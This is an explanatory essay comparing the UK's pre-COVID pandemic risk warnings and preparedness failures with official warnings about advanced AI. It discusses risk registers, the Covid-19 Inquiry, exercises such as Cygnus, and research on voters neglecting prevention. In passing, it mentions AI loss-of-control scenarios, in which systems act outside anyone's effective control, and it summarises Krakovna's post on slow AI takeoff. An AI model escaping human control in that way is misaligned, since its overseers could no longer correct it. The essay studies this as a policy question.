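# Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19 as an analogy for official warnings about advanced AI

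## The comparison and the argument it makes

Before 2020, governments ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks they faced, but most of them prepared for one poorly. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used that record as an analogy for the warnings governments now issue about advanced AI. Some of these writers expect the new warnings to have as little effect as the earlier ones did.

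In this comparison, an *official warning* is a published or recorded judgement by a government or an intergovernmental body that a named hazard could cause serious harm. The *warning-response gap* is the difference between what such a warning implies a government should do and what the government actually does before the harm occurs.

Britain is one of the better-documented cases, because its government has published its risk rankings since 2008 and a public inquiry later examined what it had done about them. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), the chair, Heather Hallett, said that officials had long considered, written about and planned for an influenza pandemic. Their preparedness was still inadequate for the pandemic that came. So a government can put the right hazard near the top of its list and still be unready for it.

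### How a risk register works

A national risk register is a government's public list of serious risks, usually with a score for the likelihood and impact of each. The UK government's register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The newest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. The previous edition, *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), was the first to draw on an assessment that officials revise on a rolling basis. The *National Risk Register* (2023) is the most useful edition for understanding the method, as it was the first to follow the classified assessment directly.

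Each risk has a hazard owner, the body responsible for preparing for it. In the UK this is the lead government department, which for a pandemic is the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials consult experts and write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the severe but plausible version of the risk that planners should prepare for. It is not a forecast of the most likely outcome, and it leaves out extremely unlikely variations. The owner then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism. Officials also score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and combine the scores into one number. Reviewers from industry, charities, academia and government challenge the assessment, and the risk is placed on a five-by-five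 matrix.

| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths (one indicator) | Impact: economic cost (one indicator) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

For the 2023 pandemic entry, officials assumed a respiratory disease that spreads without effective countermeasures. Half the population falls ill, and of those, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a country of about 67 million, that means some 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The emergency stage lasts at least nine months, possibly in several waves. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still assumes that a pandemic from an unknown pathogen could infect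 up to half the population. It lists an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, which means a 5–25% chance within five years. If the risk is the same every year, that is roughly 1% to 6% a year.

Anything above 1,000 deaths earns the top score for fatalities, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people and a pandemic that kills 840,000 score the same on that indicator. More importantly, neither axis of the matrix measures readiness. The 2023 entry does describe what a response would need: disease surveillance, contact tracing that can grow quickly, laboratory and rapid tests, stockpiles of protective equipment, border measures, and plans for excess deaths. But the UK government presented these passages as a high-level overview of capabilities that might be needed. A reader cannot tell from them how many masks are in stock, and the entry could be entirely correct even if there were none.

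An accurate ranking can also rest on too narrow a scenario. In editions before 2023, officials based the pandemic worst case on an influenza-like illness. They reasoned that any new respiratory pathogen would probably share features with influenza, spreading fast at close quarters with few easy countermeasures, so a flu plan would overlap considerably with a plan for other such diseases. Officials had identified the right kind of hazard early but had planned for only one form of it, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

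This system handles AI differently. The UK government divides risks into acute and chronic, and it classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic. An acute risk is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk, such as climate change or antimicrobial resistance, is a long-running pressure that wears down security or welfare and makes acute events more likely or worse. In 2023 the government removed chronic risks from the register's scored entries, and in July 2025 it published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. Whenever hazard owners update an acute risk, they must now show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it. For example, the assessment of cyber attacks should cover AI that automates them.

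### The argument in five premises

Writers who draw the comparison seldom set it out step by step. Reconstructed, it has five premises:

1. Official warnings about pandemics were broadly accurate.
2. Governments acted weakly on them.
3. The causes of that weak action lie in how governments work, and not in anything peculiar to pandemics.
4. Official warnings about AI pass through the same machinery.
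5. Official warnings about AI deserve credence comparable to what the pandemic warnings deserved.

Premises 1 to 4 support the prediction that governments will under-prepare for the AI harms they have warned about. "Under-prepare" means doing less than their warnings imply they should, so the prediction could come true even if advanced AI turned out to be harmless. The recommendation that governments should prepare more than they are on course to do also depends on premise 5.

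People often treat the two conclusions as one. But governments neglect plenty of bad warnings, so neglect of a warning is no evidence that it is true. The fact that a pandemic followed neglected warnings therefore doesn't show that an AI catastrophe will follow the warnings governments are neglecting now. Someone who thinks AI risk is mostly hype can accept premises 1 to 4 and be relieved by the result. Someone who takes AI risk very seriously can also reject the prediction of neglect, perhaps because AI is so visible in daily life that politicians will find it harder to ignore than a virus nobody has encountered.

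Premise 1 matters even though the argument is about government behaviour. If the pandemic warnings had been poor, governments might have been sensible to discount them, and there would be no failure to carry over to AI. The word "broadly" also matters, given the trouble with influenza.

In premise 2, weak action has to mean that governments failed to do things that would have helped. The Inquiry's first report supports this for Britain. It found that better preparation might have reduced both deaths and economic damage, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The recommendation about AI also depends on the unstated claim that preparing would help. This is harder to establish for AI than for a disease, because people know roughly what a stockpile for a disease should hold.

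The argument depends mostly on premise 3. One failure predicts another only if the same causes are at work, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blamed different kinds of causes. It found that Britain was more vulnerable to a respiratory virus because of high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and because health and social care services were already running close to capacity. These causes have no obvious counterpart in AI. Hallett also blamed significant flaws in the national system for civil emergencies, which could plausibly undermine preparation for any threat. The more of the failure these flaws explain, the stronger the prediction about AI is.

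There is some direct evidence on premise 4. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios of AI loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and control is hard or impossible to regain. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk. So AI goes through the same department and documents as a pandemic, but it is handled differently. The government tends to address chronic risks through changes of policy and strategy, and it keeps emergency planning for acute ones. If the acute track, with its worst-case scenarios and lists of capabilities, failed to produce readiness for a pandemic, it is not obvious that the chronic track will do better, but the difference between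 the tracks still weakens the premise.

Premise 5 is about the hazard itself, and the history of pandemic planning cannot settle it. The best-known text comparing the two hazards, the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, bears on this premise. Its signatories, who included leading AI researchers and the heads of AI companies, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement concerns how much priority AI deserves. It does not predict what governments will do, so it does not support the prediction. It is also not an official warning, since no government issued it.

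### Preparation and response

"Governments failed on COVID-19" can refer to two failures. One is poor preparation in the years beforehand, including thin stockpiles, little testing capacity and plans for the wrong disease. The other is slow action once people were falling ill, as when governments delayed lockdowns they later imposed anyway. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry treated the two separately. Its first module, which opened in July 2022 and reported in July 2024, dealt with resilience and preparedness, according to the Inquiry's *About this module*.

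The numbered argument concerns preparation. A late lockdown is poor evidence for it, because ministers who hesitate over a lockdown are weighing the enormous, visible harm it would do against a harm already under way. Ministers who let a stockpile run down are saving a little money on something that may never happen. A government could easily be bad at one of these decisions and good at the other. Some weeks are hard to classify as preparation or response. In February 2020 the virus was spreading in China but had barely reached most of Europe, so a European government's purchase of masks that month still narrowly counted as preparation.

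The difference also matters for AI. A late response to a pandemic can still do good, because a pandemic lasts for months and may come in waves. A government that bungles the first wave can still save lives in the second. Some of the AI harms the UK government named in 2023, such as more misinformation or a loss of economic competitiveness, are also slow enough for a late response to help, but loss of control may not be. If control is hard or impossible to regain, the outcome depends almost entirely on what governments did beforehand, and evidence that they respond well once a crisis begins is little reassurance.

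### Krakovna's post and a reply to it

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made an early and unusually clear version of the comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), written while the first wave was still recent. She labelled the post "fairly speculative". The comparison has since appeared elsewhere, including in a lecture by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and in an article from Georgetown on pandemic preparedness and AI policy.

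Krakovna argued that the pandemic had given the world's institutions time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and reach a timely consensus that there was a serious problem, and that most of them had wasted these advantages. Researchers call the transition to very advanced AI "takeoff", and many people thought a slow one would be safer because it would offer the same advantages. Krakovna used the definition of slow takeoff from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher: world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history.

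Her example of learning from experience was SARS, an earlier coronavirus that never spread across the world as COVID-19 did. Governments learned some useful lessons from SARS but failed to adapt them to COVID-19, which differed in some ways, notably that people without symptoms could pass it on. General AI might also differ from its weaker predecessors in ways that require adapting the lessons learned from them.

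She gave two examples of warning signs, one roughly about preparation and the other roughly about response. Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, but most governments did not stock up on medical supplies. Then, as the epidemic spread in China, Western countries had at least a month's notice, which most did not use to buy equipment or build up testing. This troubled her because the case was easy, with cheap precautions and a tangible, widely recognised risk. Governments that fail in such a case can hardly be expected to do better with a risk that is less tangible and less well understood.

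Consensus came late too. In March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, and anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where people who dismiss the risk would seem prudent and those who urge early action would seem to be panicking. Each advance might also stop alarming people once they decide that it was not "real" AI after all. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless more competent institutions are in place by the time general AI arrives.

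In a later comment under the post, she added evidence from the pandemic's second phase, some of it more encouraging. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, although everyone knew by then that early lockdowns work better. Several countries imposed travel bans over the Omicron variant when it was already spreading inside their borders. But she thought governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus. If institutions improve with practice, at least at handling warnings like those they have met before, limited AI disasters might teach them something. Most of these additions concern response, however, and provide little evidence about whether governments had become better at preparing.

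Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, disagreed in the comments. He first objected that AI problems may change less from one stage to the next than pandemic problems did. COVID-19 brought difficulties that recent epidemics had not. In earlier epidemics, a country short of masks could buy them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 every country had it. With AI, he expected the effects of misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) to grow much worse as systems became more powerful, while the underlying causes stayed largely the same. Lessons from weak systems would then apply to powerful ones better than the lessons of SARS applied to COVID-19.

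Another commenter was surprised by the claim that an unprecedented technology would bring fewer new problems than a virus. Shah narrowed the claim. He said AI would bring more new problems than COVID-19 had if novelty were measured from 2020, but fewer if it were measured from a couple of years before the point of no return, at least among the causes of misalignment. He also conceded that governments had failed on problems they already knew about, so novelty could not excuse those failures. This concession matters more to the numbered argument than the point he was defending, because it means that familiarity with AI problems doesn't guarantee governments will handle them well, which somewhat strengthens premise 3.

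Shah had two further objections. The first was that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the relevant decisions stretch over years, though he acknowledged that AI may bring no moment of crisis to prompt action. The second was that AI safety aims to stop dangerous systems from being built, so the fair comparison is with what governments could have done about an unknown future pandemic before COVID-19 existed. He said he did not know enough epidemiology to tell whether they had missed worthwhile measures of that kind, and that anyone who claimed they had should judge governments by what they knew at the time.

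## How accurate the pandemic warnings were, and what was done about them

Shah asked critics to judge governments by what they knew at the time. This is now possible for Britain because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published many of the assessments officials wrote before 2020, including their estimates of death tolls and likelihoods. These assessments are relevant to the first two premises, that official warnings about pandemics were broadly accurate and that governments acted weakly on them.

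A warning can be accurate about four different things:

- the class of hazard, meaning the general kind of event, such as a pandemic of a respiratory disease
- its likelihood
- its features, such as how it spreads, how many people it kills and what slows it down
- its timing

A minister who knows what class of disease might come knows there is a problem. Its likelihood helps the minister decide how much to spend, and its features help the minister decide what to buy. Timing matters less for preparation than for response, because a stockpile is useful whether the disease comes next year or in ten years.

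### The influenza entry

The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2008), the first public register, ranked pandemic influenza above every other risk for impact. According to the register, a pandemic could infect half the population and kill up to 750,000 people. The register gave no numerical probability, according to *Britain ranks flu pandemic among top threats* (2008) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. It showed only that a pandemic was somewhat less likely than a terrorist attack on transport and slightly less likely than severe weather.

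The figure of 750,000 comes from applying the illness and death rates in the 2023 entry to about 60 million people. In the 2014 assessment, officials based these rates on twentieth-century influenza pandemics and added that high illness and high death rates were relatively unlikely to occur together. They repeated the figure and the caution in the 2016 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also published. By 2019 the figure had risen to 820,000.

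The best source on likelihood is a briefing that Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in 2018, quoted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. A senior official told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any given year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. That is about 14% over five years. Two pandemics occurred in the register's first twelve years, swine flu in 2009 and COVID-19 in 2020. At 3% a year, the chance of that was only about one in twenty. If anything, the estimate was low, but two events are very little evidence about a yearly probability.

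The briefing put the yearly likelihood of any pandemic, 3%, next to the death toll of the worst plausible one, 750,000. Of the three pandemics the 3% was based on, the one in 1918–19 killed an estimated 228,000 people in the UK and the other two were much less severe, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010). A busy minister could easily have concluded that there was a 3% chance each year of 750,000 deaths, which is surely too high.

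The UK's death toll from COVID-19 fell within the range officials had published. In 2010 the Cabinet Office estimated that a pandemic could cause 50,000 to 750,000 additional deaths. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) lowered the bottom of the range to 20,000. Doctors had recorded more than 235,000 UK deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Independent. The comparison is rough because the 750,000 estimate doesn't account for any measures taken against the disease, whereas the 235,000 deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines.

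The influenza entry was about right on scale but wrong about the virus, which mattered because the planned countermeasures depended on which virus it was. Planners counted on having antiviral drugs from the start and a vaccine within four to six months. They also thought containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so they expected it to spread and planned to deal with the consequences.

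### The entry for new diseases

Officials did not forget about other diseases. They gave "emerging infectious diseases" a separate entry, with a far milder worst case.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: UK deaths | New infectious disease: UK deaths | New infectious disease: people ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010, public | 50,000–750,000 | no figure | about 250, as in Toronto's SARS outbreak |
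| 2014, classified | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2015, public | 20,000–750,000 | about 100 | about 2,000 |
| 2016, classified | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2018, internal form | not covered | 40–70 | 200 |
| 2019, classified | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Measured against the 2019 figure, COVID-19 killed over a thousand times as many people as the worst case for a new disease.

The 2018 form, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released as *Risk assessment template* (2023), shows the officials' reasoning. They modelled the scenario on South Korea's 2015 outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that is much deadlier than COVID-19 but spreads poorly between people. One traveller started that outbreak, which spread mostly through hospitals and reached 186 cases and 38 deaths. The officials imagined a similar outbreak in Britain, with about 200 people ill, elective operations postponed for up to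 two months and a cost of £6.9 billion, much of it from lost tourism. They expected no school closures and no effect on the railways. They put the likelihood at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over two years (the form's explanatory note gives the same odds over five years) and rated their confidence in that estimate as low.

Parts of this are very close to what happened. The officials described an airborne disease, caused by a coronavirus, that starts abroad and reaches Britain by plane before anyone has identified it, with no vaccine and no proven treatment. They also listed many of the right capabilities for dealing with it, including disease surveillance, contact tracing, protective equipment and quarantine facilities, but they expected to need these for only a couple of hundred patients.

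The numbers were small because officials expected to stop the outbreak mainly through infection control around identified cases. This works if people become infectious when they become visibly ill, because the health service can then find them and trace their contacts, but it works much less well if people without symptoms pass the disease on. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the failure to anticipate asymptomatic transmission made Britain's response ineffective. They make this point about the influenza plan, but it fits the new-disease scenario better. The influenza planners already expected the virus to spread whatever they did, so asymptomatic transmission would have changed little for them.

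COVID-19 had features of both entries. It spread on the scale of the influenza scenario, but slowing it required the tracing and isolation that officials had planned only for small outbreaks. Neither scenario included a new disease that reached pandemic scale, so nobody had assessed how likely one was.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the missing scenario a fundamental error and said that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her team lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Experts across the Western world also considered influenza the greatest danger. The Inquiry's judgement is only partly hindsight. In 2013 the government's own expert committee had called an event on the scale of SARS "likely" but declined to estimate anything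 beyond it, and officials then treated the SARS-sized event as the worst case. In the 2018 form they acknowledged that a new airborne disease could cause sustained spread between people, but they left that possibility out of the numbers.

### American and international warnings

In January 2019, Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, warned Congress about pandemics in the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. The 2018 assessment had been more specific, naming MERS and two strains of bird flu as having pandemic potential if they came to spread efficiently between people. Neither assessment gave a numerical probability.

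The political scientist Erik Dahl, writing in Just Security, noted that Coats had also warned about cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, great power competition and environmental change. Even a willing policymaker would not have known where to start. Dahl distinguishes "strategic" warning that a kind of event will come at some point from "tactical" warning about a specific threat as it arises, and he thinks leaders rarely act on the strategic kind. That may well be true, but it is a weak excuse for poor preparation. A government can use tactical warning to decide when to close a border or cancel a concert, but by then it has little chance to build a laboratory network.

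The warning that looks best in retrospect is the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019), published that September, about three months before doctors in Wuhan reported the first cases. It is a borderline case of an official warning, because the World Health Organization and the World Bank had convened the board in 2018 as an independent panel whose members spoke for themselves. The report described a "very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world economy. It did not tie the threat to influenza, and it allowed for a natural, accidental or deliberate origin.

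The Board's projected death toll rests on an unexplained assumption. The Board presented it as what a disease like the 1918 influenza would do today, in a world with four times as many people. It also stated that the 1918 pandemic killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8% of the population. The same share of the 2019 population would be over 200 million, so the Board must have assumed a much milder pandemic. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The Board said the chances of such a pandemic were growing but gave no probability.

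| Warning | Class | Likelihood | Features | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK influenza entry | right, if the class is "pandemic" | about right | scale plausible, virus and countermeasures wrong | none given |
| UK new-disease entry | right, including the virus family | given only for a small outbreak | origin right, spread and deaths badly wrong | none given |
| US threat assessments | right | no number | few given | none given |
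| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | right | no number | right but general, deaths too high | none given |

The warnings with the fewest mistakes were also the least specific. The Board sensibly didn't name a disease, so it avoided wrongly predicting influenza, but this gave health ministries less to plan with. The British officials gave numbers that could be used for planning, but many of them were wrong.

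### What governments did

The British government did prepare for influenza. By 2010 it held enough of the antiviral drug Tamiflu to treat 80% of the population, up from 25% before swine flu, and had agreements to buy vaccine for everyone if needed. By 2015 it planned to keep antivirals for only 50%. The Department of Health published a pandemic influenza strategy in 2011. In 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, and by 2019 officials had a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill. The government never took the bill through Parliament, but officials drew on it for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

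Much of the other preparation helped little. Tamiflu acts on influenza viruses and does not help against a coronavirus. The 2011 strategy was supposed to be adaptable, with the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything", but nobody updated it before 2020, and the government virtually abandoned it once COVID-19 arrived. Planners had aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The Inquiry observed that people who called Britain well prepared meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

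The government did much less about new diseases. In successive editions of the register between 2008 and 2019, officials wrote that the Department of Health had a national contingency plan for SARS that would be the basis for handling any future outbreak. The Inquiry asked for the plan and never received it. It got an interim plan from one health agency, dated December 2003, and a 2014 plan for MERS that another agency had marked as internal, and concluded that it was not satisfied a national plan had ever existed. The register may therefore have given readers false reassurance along with the warning. Emma Reed, who took charge of emergency preparedness at the health department in February 2018, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her.

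Governments also ran exercises, which are the best evidence on premise 2 because they show what officials knew about their own weaknesses. In February 2016, British health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. One resulting action was to compare quarantine with self-isolation for different kinds of contacts, including people without symptoms. So some officials had thought about roughly the right problem four years before COVID-19.

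Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 900 people from central and local government, the health service and other bodies worked through the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, later reported that the government had fully addressed only eight by June 2020. This reflects worse on the government than the missing coronavirus scenario does, because Cygnus tested the disease that Britain had prepared for.

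The American counterpart was Crimson Contagion, which the Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019 with other federal agencies and twelve states. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge, and the organisers found that the country could not make enough protective equipment for itself. The exercise is good evidence that the US was unready, but it is weak evidence that the government ignored the findings, because officials had only about three months to act on the draft report of October 2019.

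Other countries had mostly done less. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reported that only a third of countries had the capacities required by the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty. Fifty-nine countries had written national action plans for health security, but none had fully funded its plan, although most countries could have reached an acceptable level of preparedness for one or two dollars per person a year. International preparations were also biased towards influenza. Governments had an agreement on sharing samples of pandemic influenza viruses, but not one for other diseases with pandemic potential. Manufacturers could make an estimated 6.4 billion doses of influenza vaccine a year, but researchers had made very little progress on drugs or vaccines for other respiratory pathogens.

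### The ranking that put America and Britain first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The US came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. Both later had high death tolls from COVID-19, and people have mocked the index ever since. Critics tend to leave out that the index also reported an average score of about 40 and found no country fully prepared.

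Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared wealthy countries and concluded that the index did not predict how well those countries handled the virus. Across 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

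Ledesma and colleagues (2023), by contrast, used excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. This seems the better method, because countries with good laboratories and records count more of their COVID-19 deaths and rich countries have older populations, so raw figures make well-prepared countries look worse. The finding doesn't show that the index ranked the top countries correctly, but it does suggest that the capacities in the index were worth having, which the recommendation to prepare more depends on.

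### What remains of the first two premises

Premise 2 holds best for influenza. British officials had warned of a severe influenza pandemic, tested their plans against one and found them insufficient, but had not finished acting on most of the lessons. For new diseases, the gap between warning and response is smaller than it first appears, because officials who expect 200 deaths have little reason to set up mass testing or a national tracing system. The main failure there was that the warning was too mild. The prediction about AI should therefore allow for a government being unprepared either because it neglected an alarming assessment or because it wrote a mild one and prepared roughly as much as it warranted.

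Premise 1 holds in a weaker form. The warnings were right about the class of threat and, where officials gave a number for pandemics in general, about right on likelihood. That is enough to blame a government that ranked pandemics first for over a decade and then claimed that COVID-19 had come out of nowhere. It also justifies general abilities such as testing, contact tracing and stocks of protective equipment, which help against most respiratory diseases. But the warnings were too imprecise for the government to know which drugs to buy, how many patients to plan for, or whether to try to stop the disease from spreading at all.

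## Why the warnings produced so little, and which causes carry over

Most of what is known about why Britain was unprepared for COVID-19 comes from a single inquiry. That inquiry can establish what went wrong, but not whether the same faults would have undermined preparation for a different hazard. Premise 3, that the causes lie in how governments work, therefore needs support from outside health, and research on floods, hurricanes and wars provides some.

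The term "warning-response gap" comes from research on preventing wars, where later writers credit it to Alexander George and Jane Holl. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), they treated acting on a warning as a separate problem from getting one. Much of the work on early warning had assumed that better forecasts would lead fairly directly to better prevention. Forecasts did improve, but researchers kept complaining that decision makers made little use of them. *Warning Without Response*, a more recent publication from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, likewise reports that even robust warning systems rarely prompt timely political action and seldom come with measures designed for prevention.

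So governments neglect good warnings about things other than disease, but similar failures can have different causes. A government that mediates in a foreign civil war spends money on people who cannot vote for it, unlike one that buys masks for its own citizens. Researchers who study missed opportunities look mainly at failures, so their work is a poor guide to how often governments act in time.

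### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Politicians get little thanks for preventing a flood, because nobody sees the flood that didn't happen, whereas people who are given money after a flood know they need it. If voters reward only relief, a government that wants to be re-elected will spend too little on prevention, even if its ministers believe every warning they read.

Healy and Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using data from about 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they matched the vote for the president's party with the damage from natural disasters and the federal spending of the previous three years. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. Between 1985 and 2004 the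 federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote, controlling for disaster damage and the party's previous result. They also compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so that counties that always flood or always vote Republican would not distort the estimates. They measured spending as ln(dollars per person + 1), so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before.

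In their fullest model, the coefficient for relief was 0.454. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. They calculated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.34 to 0.07, so the true effect could easily be zero. Even the top of that range is far below the estimate for relief.

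The preparedness spending that voters ignored was good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending, or about $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore prevented $7.37 in damage, or about $15 after counting later years and allowing for interest and depreciation. These are averages over past projects, and governments probably did the most urgent projects first, so an additional dollar would save less.

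The figures are still better evidence that preparation pays than the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's argument, because Healy and Malhotra also counted the places where a government prepared and no disaster came. The Inquiry's report treats the enormous cost of the pandemic as proof, but almost any precaution looks cheap after a disaster.

It is less clear why voters behave this way. They rewarded relief about equally whether it came just before the election or earlier in the term, so they were not simply forgetful. They ignored large preparedness projects as well as small ones. They also ignored projects that began and ended under the same president, so they were probably not confused about whom to credit. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so it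 is impossible to tell from the data whether voters are indifferent to prevention or just to benefits they share with everyone else.

For AI the distinction hardly matters, because precautions against loss of control would benefit everyone and pay nobody directly. This cause carries over where voters cannot see the harm that the precautions prevent, and is weaker where they can. After the September 11 attacks the US government invested heavily, and perhaps excessively, in airport security, which Healy and Malhotra attribute partly to the visibility of that security. Voters might likewise reward action against AI harms they already encounter, such as fraud with cloned voices, but not action against other AI harms. The study also covers only spending, whereas much of AI policy consists of rules for companies.

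### Preparedness decays between crises

When a disaster doesn't happen, a finance ministry looking for savings cannot easily tell whether prevention worked or the danger never arrived. The UK officially recorded 457 deaths from swine flu in 2009–10, and the pandemic had less impact than a typical flu season. A health department that had spent years preparing for something far worse could easily have seemed wasteful.

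The US government gave out most of the N95 masks in its Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies during the swine flu pandemic and had not properly replaced them by 2020. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who described the stockpile of protective equipment as severely inadequate. The article also mentions warehouses of rotting N95 masks.

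Tabarrok (2020) argued in *Pandemic Trust Fund* that rare disasters get political attention only when they happen, and gave the example of hospitals that lost their funding before anyone had used them. He therefore argued that governments should, while the attention lasts, spend a large sum on things that will yield benefits for years. This could work well for a laboratory but less well for masks, because someone has to keep paying to store and replace them.

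New Orleans is a good example from outside health. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a programme to improve the city's flood defences, which was due to finish in 1978. It moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real drop was probably smaller, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

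Budget decay would affect AI preparations that need money every year, such as a team of government specialists who test new systems. It would affect a law less, although someone still has to enforce it. A budget can only decay after a government has built it up, so this cause matters more to what happens some years after a burst of concern than to whether the burst occurs.

Tabarrok later discussed these problems in a wider review of the economics of disaster preparedness, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025). He argued that short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and officials' fear of blame predictably produced an inadequate response to COVID-19, and that the mistakes resembled those in earlier disasters. If he is right, premise 3 is well supported, because ministers make AI policy under the same incentives. He also rejected calls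 for institutional reform as "romantic" and preferred measures that can work within existing politics, including wastewater surveillance, prediction markets and libraries of vaccines developed in advance. Several of these are specific to disease, so people who accept his explanation for AI would have to find equivalents.

### A register entry is mistaken for readiness

Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, disagreed with Tabarrok about remedies and called for radical reform of institutions. Her report identified five flaws in British risk assessment:

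- Officials relied too much on a single pandemic scenario.
- They planned to deal with the effects of a disease and gave too little thought to preventing its spread.
- They underestimated how one emergency, or the response to it, could set off others.
- They neglected long-term risks and the people most vulnerable to them.
- They did not connect the assessment of a risk closely enough to the plan for dealing with it.

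Because of the last flaw, people can mistake an entry in a risk register for readiness. Once a hazard has an entry, a score and an owner, a minister can reasonably assume that somebody is dealing with it. By 2019, British officials had given too little attention to the technology, skills and infrastructure they would need in a pandemic, including a testing and tracing system that could grow quickly. Yet many people in Britain and abroad believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world.

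The Welsh Government's internal risk register is a clearer case than the national one, because officials used it to score their own ability to limit the damage, and the scores implied improvement. Andrew Goodall, who later became the Welsh Government's most senior official, admitted to the Inquiry that the entries were too general and "probably gave some inappropriate assurance". The 2019 edition did not mention pandemic influenza specifically and covered all civil emergencies with the phrase "disruption event".

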